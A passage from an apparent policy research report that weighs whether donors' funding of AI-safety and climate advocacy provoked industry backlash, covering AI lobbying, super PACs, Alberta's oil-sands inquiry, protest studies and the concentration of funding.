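If donors' grants had prompted the AI industry to lobby, lobbying should have grown after the largest grants. Open Philanthropy gave CSET, the Georgetown think tank, $55 million in 2019 and $42 million in 2021. Only about 160 organisations lobbied on AI in 2022, according to the OpenSecrets count cited by ABC News. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity, much less than it had given CSET, yet the number of organisations lobbying on AI nearly tripled, to 460.

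The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a much better explanation for this. Within a few months, it made AI look profitable and led Congress to consider regulating it. Because both happened at once, the counts don't show which companies feared a law and which hoped for government contracts. They also include supporters of regulation, such as the Center for AI Safety.

Grants may also have contributed to the opposition after a delay. Think tanks that had spent four years on AI policy had proposals ready when senators wanted some, which could have made regulation seem closer. In that case, the grants would have provoked lobbying only because the work they funded was useful to senators.

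### The Senate vote and the launch of Leading the Future

Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had supported a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Leading the Future was announced eight weeks later.

The group's launch plans fit the view that it was a response to this defeat. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that it would start work in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. New York and California, two of the largest states, both had bills on the most advanced AI systems awaiting a decision that month. The investors had learned that Congress would not protect them from state legislatures.

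AI-safety donors deserve little of the credit or blame for the vote to remove the ban, which members of both parties had opposed for many reasons. The margin also overstates the opposition, because the ban's supporters gave up at the end, and even Ted Cruz, who had promoted it, voted to remove it. Donor-funded groups probably did more to turn the state bills into serious proposals. To that extent, their advocacy helped provoke the super PACs, but only because it came close to succeeding.

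The cryptocurrency industry is the closest thing to a control group. It faced hostile regulators and sceptical senators, but no network of foundations comparable to the one that funds AI policy work, and it still built the super PAC Fairshake. A wealthy industry that expects regulation will evidently build a super PAC even without a billionaire funding the other side.

Fairshake is an imperfect control because the AI investors copied it. Its apparent success in November 2024 gave them a method, experienced staff and a reason to think their money would work. In Patashnik's terms, they had acquired the means. They might have started an AI super PAC in 2025 even if the Senate had kept the ban.

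Opponents' statements are the main evidence that they were reacting to donors. Sacks blamed "propaganda money" for the public's distrust of AI. But Leading the Future's launch statement named no funders, and Quiroz-Gutierrez thought the group would also help respond to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, prize-winning computer scientists whose warnings about AI don't depend on a foundation's advertising.

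Naming a powerful enemy can also help a group rally supporters and raise money, whether or not that enemy is its real reason for acting. Bishin and colleagues describe how opponents of gay rights used each new bill to remind supporters of a threat and ask them for money. The super PAC Leading the Future had similar reasons to describe its opponents as large. Andreessen was also a committed opponent of regulation, with a large financial interest, long before the super PAC existed.

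The best evidence of a reaction to political money in the AI dispute is on the pro-regulation side, where Carson and Stewart started Public First to counter Leading the Future. But even they had another motive, because the industry's campaign for preemption threatened state laws they supported.

### Alberta

Alberta's inquiry was about foreign donations to campaigns against the oil sands. If Canadians had paid for the same campaigns, Jason Kenney would have had no foreign money to investigate.

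The inquiry targeted the donors' money, but its timing depended on other things. American and Canadian groups were planning the campaign by 2008, eleven years before the inquiry. In between, the price of oil fell by almost half, and Kenney's party won the 2019 election. This fits Meyer and Staggenborg's conditions well, since the industry felt threatened, the campaigners had won some pipeline fights, and a government friendly to the industry had just taken power.

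The war room is a more doubtful case. Kenney created it to answer the campaigns' claims about the oil industry, and a province with a damaged economy might have paid for that no matter who funded the campaigners. Their foreign funding made the war room easier to defend to voters. It probably also explains the anger of people with no job or shares in oil, a reaction SoRelle would call backlash.

### A judgement for each case

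The grades below cover only direct reactions to donors' money, not opposition that advocates caused by making a policy more likely to pass.

| Case | Most likely trigger | Direct reaction to donors' money | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Climate Coalition, 1989 | Climate science in the news, and limits on ozone-destroying chemicals | None that anyone has found | High |
| Conservative think tanks on climate | Hostility to regulation, then pending treaties and bills | Small | Moderate |
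| Coal industry advertising, 2008–09 | The prospect of a carbon limit | Some, through fundraising that cited Gore's budget | Moderate |
| Growth in AI lobbying, 2023 | ChatGPT and the start of work on AI laws | Little or none | High |
| Cruz's letter to RAND, 2024 | Biden's AI order | Substantial, since he relied on reporting about the grants | Moderate |
| Leading the Future, 2025 | State AI bills, the Senate vote and Fairshake's example | Possible, probably more in its rhetoric than its existence | Low to moderate |
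| Alberta's inquiry, 2019 | A slump in oil and a change of government | Large | High |
| Alberta's war room, 2019 | The campaigns and the slump | Some | Low |

The direct reactions to advocacy spending are mostly investigations, letters and slogans, which cost opponents little. The largest sums came from industries that had a lot of money at stake and feared a law. Leading the Future is the hardest case to judge because its founders had all of these motives, and even a modest effect of advocacy on a fund that large could outweigh many advocacy grants.

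### Data that could separate the explanations

The dates on which foundations publish their grants may offer the easiest test, because a foundation may approve a grant months before listing it online. Opponents' spending should rise after the listing if they are reacting to news of the grant, and after a hearing or committee vote if they are reacting to what the grant achieved. US lobbying reports are quarterly and list the bills that companies lobbied on, but not which side they took. Researchers would have to infer that from share prices, as Meng and Rode did for the 2009 climate bill.

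State legislatures are considering hundreds of AI bills, some supported by donor-funded groups and others by parents' groups or unions, which allows a second comparison. If industry lobbies equally hard against bills with similar content and prospects, regardless of who supports them, donor funding is probably not causing the opposition. However, donors may prefer bills that already look likely to pass, which would attract more opposition anyway. Where betting markets on the bills exist, their prices would help correct for this.

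Bishin and colleagues' experiment would be easy to adapt. Researchers could describe the same AI bill to all participants and vary only who paid to promote it, such as a billionaire, a company or thousands of small donors. They could then ask participants whether they would write to a legislator or give money to stop the bill. Party activists and regular political donors would be better subjects than the general public, since the Iowa campaign relied on a few donors and their committed supporters.

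Private documents would be more useful for studying the largest opponents. Brulle could reconstruct the Global Climate Coalition's motives because its papers had reached archives and its former officials were willing to talk. Nobody has published comparable material on Leading the Future, such as the presentations its founders showed to investors in July and August 2025. Those would show whether they asked for money to fight state laws or to fight Open Philanthropy. Because so few people paid for the group, their letters and emails would be better evidence of why it exists than any survey.

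## Quiet funding, public campaigns and broad coalitions compared

Donors have to choose how to fund advocacy before anyone has tested which approach provokes the least backlash. Some pay experts to work privately with officials. Others pay for campaigns to win over voters, because opponents find it harder to block or undo a popular policy. Donors can also share the work with other funders and with groups whose politics differ from their own, so that opponents have no single rich person to attack. Most large funders do some of each, which makes the approaches hard to compare.

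### Quiet work with officials

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants, defended quiet work in a forum post, posting as lukeprog. He thought most concrete progress on the worst AI risks had come from "dozens of people toiling away mostly behind-the-scenes for years". He said this progress arguably included government AI safety institutes, the EU's draft code of practice for general-purpose AI, AI companies' own safety policies, and US export controls on chips and chip-making equipment.

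Muehlhauser was comparing his view with that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who says that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die. Muehlhauser wanted people who believe this to say so loudly and often, because he saw a lack of political will as the greatest barrier to reducing the risk. But he expected public argument to have limited effect while the evidence was unclear, AI had automated little of the economy, and AI failures had killed few people.

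Export controls are the best-documented item on Muehlhauser's list. Ben Buchanan, who helped design them, came from CSET, which Open Philanthropy funded. The example supports Muehlhauser's argument, although he was judging work that his employer, Open Philanthropy, had helped make possible.

In the contest model, opponents organise once advocacy spending passes a threshold, and spending on a few experts who advise officials may never reach it. But few people outside government then have a reason to defend what the experts achieve. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office, apparently with little political damage to himself.

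Exposure of quiet funding can do more lasting damage. Open Philanthropy listed its grants online, but the Horizon fellowships still looked secret after a reporter compiled the list. Jeff Alstott's request to keep his licensing plan off the public internet strengthened that impression.

Political scientists have measured how much less persuasive a message becomes when people learn who paid for it, mostly using attack advertisements. Dowling and Wichowsky (2013) found that an outside group's attack did less harm to its target when people saw information about the group's donors. Ridout, Franz and Fowler (2015) found that an attack from an unknown group was more persuasive than one from a candidate, but that disclosing the group's donors removed this advantage. Anonymity therefore has some value to donors, which probably explains part of the appeal of 501(c)(4) groups.

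These experiments are only a rough guide to quiet policy work. A Senate aide reading a think tank's report has more time to judge the argument than a voter watching a short advertisement, and may care more or less about the funder. The experiments also did not test whether people react worse to a donor whom a journalist exposes than to one who was open from the start, which a foundation needs to know.

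In the contest model, advocates who spend $16 million against opponents with $400 million at stake have a 20% chance of passing their bill. Suppose that naming the donor at the outset reduces their credibility by a fifth, while a later exposure reduces it by 70%. Open funding then gives the bill an 18% chance. Quiet funding gives it 20% if the donor stays secret and 11% if not, so it is better only if the probability of exposure is below about 23%. Both credibility losses are invented, but within a few years a reporter will probably notice a network with dozens of fellows and a public grant list.

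### Campaigns for public support

Theda Skocpol blamed the defeat of the 2009 climate bill partly on insider bargaining without a network of local groups to back it up. *Strategic philanthropy in the post-Cap-and-Trade years* (Nisbet, 2018) reviews other writers who agreed and wanted foundations to fund grassroots organising. Their best example came from California, where funders had supported groups in minority communities. In 2010, the year the federal bill died, that organising helped defeat a referendum, backed by the oil industry, to roll back the state's climate laws. This is a good example of public support surviving an organised attack, but most California voters already favoured climate policy.

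Gunther (2018), in *The failure of climate philanthropy*, makes a similar complaint about the funders. ClimateWorks and the Energy Foundation, an older organisation that also passes on other foundations' money, had together taken in more than $2.2 billion since 2008 from foundations that wanted experts to decide where it would do the most good. Much of the money went overseas, so the total does not show how much they spent on American voters.

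Foundations did change course after 2010. Nisbet examined 2,502 grants worth $556.7 million that 19 foundations made for climate and energy work in the United States between 2011 and 2015. About 27% of the money paid for communication, media and mobilisation. But over three-quarters of the $23.3 million for mobilising people on climate change went to two well-established national organisations. The MacArthur Foundation gave $10 million to the Nature Conservancy, and the Hewlett Foundation gave $8 million to the Partnership Project, which coordinates campaigns for the major environmental groups.

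The most prominent campaigns received very little from the 19 foundations, which gave about $1.3 million specifically for persuading institutions to sell their fossil-fuel shares and $155,000 for opposing the Keystone XL oil pipeline and similar projects. Nisbet thinks the campaigns against Keystone and fracking (a method of drilling for gas) probably deepened the divide between the parties, because Republican donors and activists could use them to rally voters. If he is right, the size of a grant is a poor guide to the opposition it provokes. But he adds that other donors or more general grants may also have paid for these campaigns.

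The billionaire Tom Steyer spent about $150 million over successive elections to mobilise climate voters for Democrats, but in 2016 Republicans still won the presidency and kept control of Congress. According to Nisbet, climate advocates clearly influenced the Democratic Party and won major policies in states that Democrats dominate. The campaigns seem to have gained the Democrats' commitment but made Republicans harder to persuade.

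### What disruptive protest does to support

Nisbet's view of polarisation is hard to test because many other things happened in the decade it covers. Researchers can test the narrower claim that people turn against a movement when its protesters go too far.

*The activist's dilemma* (2020), by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, reports six experiments on how extreme protest tactics affect support for a movement. The experiments had 3,399 participants in total, according to the psychology site Psyciencia, and the researchers registered their plans for three of the experiments in advance. Participants read about protests by movements that included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. Some of the protesters used tactics that people see as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both, such as blocking highways or vandalising property. Participants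 gave less support to movements that used these tactics, and their own politics made little difference. Conservatives lost sympathy even for anti-abortion protesters who blocked the entrance to a clinic, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. The participants' answers suggest that they judged the tactics immoral, felt less connected to the protesters, and so identified less with the movement.

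Activists may not expect this reaction. The same researchers surveyed 121 of them, and all but seven were at least somewhat willing to take extreme action. The activists believed such action would win their causes more public support.

Radicals may still help the moderates in their own movement by making them look reasonable, which the sociologist Herbert Haines named the radical flank effect. Waging Nonviolence (2022) reports that he found it in donations to seven large American civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) looked for it around a real protest in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, surveying 1,415 people before and after the group Just Stop Oil spent a week in November 2022 disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. Simpson had already found the effect in two online experiments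 with 2,772 people, in which radical tactics produced it but a radical agenda did not.

Other researchers used invented news stories. For *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues wrote one about a British protest over university catering and another about an American campaign against fracking. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes research in which people in Australia and the UK read about either peaceful rallies or blockades and spray paint. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* compares increasingly extreme climate protests with a control group.

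| Study | Support for the disruptive protesters | Support for moderates or the wider cause |
|---|---|---|
| *The activist's dilemma* | Fell | Support for the central cause fell in five of six experiments |
| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* | Fell, and fell further as tactics became more extreme | Support for climate policies fell; moderates gained nothing |
| Work described by Anthropocene Magazine | Fell | No sign of a fall |
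| Dasch and colleagues | Fell in the American experiment | Moderates gained in the British experiment |
| Simpson's online experiments | – | Moderates gained |
| Ostarek and colleagues | – | Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, gained as people became more aware of Just Stop Oil |

Disruptive protesters fairly reliably lose support, but findings differ on how they affect support for others. Ostarek's study is the only one in the table that follows reactions to an actual protest, though people who had noticed Just Stop Oil may have differed in other ways from people who had not.

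James Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, objects that the experiments show every participant a protest, but in real life extreme protests get much more coverage than peaceful ones, so a tactic that wins less support per viewer could win more in total. Ozden, who also worked on the M25 study, is right about the coverage. But his conclusion holds only if extreme protests make each viewer at least slightly more favourable. The comparison with a control group suggests they make viewers less favourable, in which case a bigger audience makes the loss bigger. The loss may be temporary, since Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* cites newer work in which the backlash to disruptive animal-rights protests did not last.

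The findings are mildly encouraging for a foundation, because the advertising, reports and peaceful campaigns it is likely to fund are not the tactics that reduced support for movements in these experiments. The radical flank effect is less useful to a foundation than it seems, because moderates gain by contrast with radicals, and that contrast could disappear if the public learned that one donor was funding both. None of the studies measured what opponents spent in response, and a few donors can defeat a cause that is gaining public support, as they did in Iowa.

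### Why one funder looks like a power grab

Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, argued in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024) that the AI safety community provokes resistance by accumulating power. He calls a community "structurally power-seeking" if it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its power, whatever its motives. His examples include raising a lot of money, gaining influence in governments and companies, recruiting students, and favoring people who worry about AI risk when hiring and making grants. He thinks AI safety does more of this than most other causes because its members feel great urgency, judge actions by their results, and come from a narrow elite.

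Outsiders can't easily check anybody's motives, so they look at who will end up with more power and resist them. Ngo's examples of this resistance were the accelerationist movement, conspiratorial journalism and criticism of billionaires' funding. He proposed two remedies. The first was legitimacy, gained through work that informs the public or stops anyone from getting too much power over AI. The second was competence, which means caring less about whether officials already worry about AI and more about whether they can handle a crisis. He also warned against seeing it as your job to "ensure" that things go well, because people who do try to control others, meet resistance, and then want more control.

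Several commenters on Ngo's post thought his employer, OpenAI, affected his view. They said OpenAI was seeking far more power than any nonprofit and would benefit if safety advocates had less influence. Ngo added a note about his job and replied that the public already knew that companies seek power. His conflict of interest is a reason to check his argument, but it doesn't make it wrong.

Other objections were about substance. One commenter doubted that anyone could show that AI safety is more power-seeking than the Sierra Club, and another pointed out that the Gates Foundation lobbies governments and seeks other billionaires' money. A third thought backlash against environmentalism was largely inevitable because the movement makes polluters pay for their damage. The same would apply to any AI law that costs companies money, even if its supporters were modest.

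The sharpest dispute was about the accelerationists. Ngo claimed that they had grown from anonymous posters into a political force largely because safety advocates had attacked open-source AI, models that anyone can download and modify. He had talked to libertarians who moved towards the accelerationists over their shared opposition to SB 1047, the California AI bill. His critics replied that people who want the fastest possible progress would have fought any rule that slowed it. Marc Andreessen fits the critics' account, since he was attacking the idea of regulation by June 2023. The libertarians Ngo talked to may fit his account, but a few conversations aren't enough to tell how many people changed sides.

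His remedies have not clearly worked either. One commenter joked that a future post would complain about society's defences against people who try to be legitimate, starting with public criticism of anyone who tries to persuade the public. David Sacks's complaint about "propaganda money" was much like that criticism.

### Adding funders and allies

Ngo's critics also argued that AI safety was not one bloc. The head of Lightcone, the nonprofit that runs the forum LessWrong, said that his organisation could not receive any money that Open Philanthropy recommended. Commenters attributed this partly to the damage that Moskovitz felt such grants did to his reputation. Ngo compared the critics' argument to an Episcopalian insisting that he has nothing to do with the Baptists, although they visit each other's churches and support many of the same policies. He suggested judging how separate two groups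 are by how fiercely they fight and how many policies they share. By that standard, a second funder adds little independence if it pays similar people to ask for the same law.

Muehlhauser also wants more funders. In a post about Open Philanthropy's grantmaking, he hoped for several as large as Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, and thought a broader mix of strategies would make the field more resilient. Open Philanthropy was advising more than 20 other philanthropists and had helped move tens of millions of dollars of their money in a year. He wrote that a policy group outside the United States is better off with local donors, and that other grantees may prefer a funder without Open Philanthropy's connections to AI companies.

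These donors are independent and decline most of the recommendations, but they hear about opportunities from the same adviser. One critic estimated that Good Ventures still supplied about 95% of the money Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser said this was untrue, including for his own team.

Finding conservative allies has been harder. Muehlhauser called work with conservative audiences especially urgent because most people in AI policy are personally left of centre. Good Ventures had told his team that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy. He said this mattered little, since other donors had millions of dollars available and his team had found few good projects. His critics thought the restriction discouraged people from starting such projects. Both explanations could be true, because conservatives who expect the largest donor to refuse may never apply,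 and its staff would then see few applicants.

Climate philanthropy had many foundations, but its funding was similarly concentrated. Four of the 19 foundations that Nisbet studied provided 52% of the money he tracked. He writes that 20 organisations received more than half of the money, but by his own totals they received 41% ($230.4 million of $556.7 million). Eighteen of the 20 worked mainly at national level, and most specialised in policy analysis, lobbying or legal action. An earlier study by other researchers had found that foundations supported local activists more than their critics acknowledged, so the funding was concentrated but not closed to outsiders.

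The grants also left out most potential allies on the right. The foundations spent about $2 million engaging conservatives and Republicans, less than half of one per cent of the total. They gave $1.3 million for carbon capture and storage, which buries carbon dioxide instead of releasing it, and nothing to promote nuclear power. Many conservatives supported both technologies, and some analysts thought that ignoring them had ruled out possible compromises. Funding nuclear research might have won a few Republican allies, but coal companies would still have lost money under a carbon limit.

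Adding funders doesn't solve this if they agree on the plan beforehand. In 2018, 29 foundations pledged $4 billion over five years to cut emissions, according to *Climate Philanthropy and the Four Billion (Dollars, That Is)* in Issues in Science and Technology. Opponents can portray 29 foundations that share a strategy as a cartel at least as easily as they can attack a single billionaire.

Genuinely broad coalitions also have a drawback, because allies make demands. The corporate members of USCAP wanted free permits, and the unions in Guardrails Alliance want workers' rights. In the contest model, a new partner helps only if it raises the advocates' budget by a larger percentage than its demands raise what opponents stand to lose. If a partner raises the budget from $16 million to $20 million, but its demands raise what opponents stand to lose from $400 million to $600 million, the bill's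 chance of passing falls from 20% to 18%.

### Whether AI-risk donors should pay for super PACs

Commentators on the 2026 elections disagreed about the super PACs that want stricter AI rules. Nathan Calvin saw them as a valuable response to the industry's threats, the Campaign Legal Center objected to either side spending so much, and Transformer mainly wanted to know the donors' names.

Transformer's demand would take away some of the advantage that unnamed donors had in the advertising experiments. Super PACs can lose that advantage anyway if an opponent names a likely donor, as Leading the Future did in New York. A super PAC funded mostly by a 501(c)(4) therefore draws attention like a public campaign and runs the same risk of exposure as quiet funding. The money can become the issue even when the donor is publicly known, as it did for Carrick Flynn in Oregon.

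Donors can avoid some of this by giving to candidates directly. Campaigns must publish the names of people who give more than $200, and the candidate decides what the advertisements say. But federal law limited each person to $3,500 per candidate for a primary in 2026. Nearly 3,000 people would have to give the maximum to match the $10 million that Sam Bankman-Fried's super PAC spent on Flynn.
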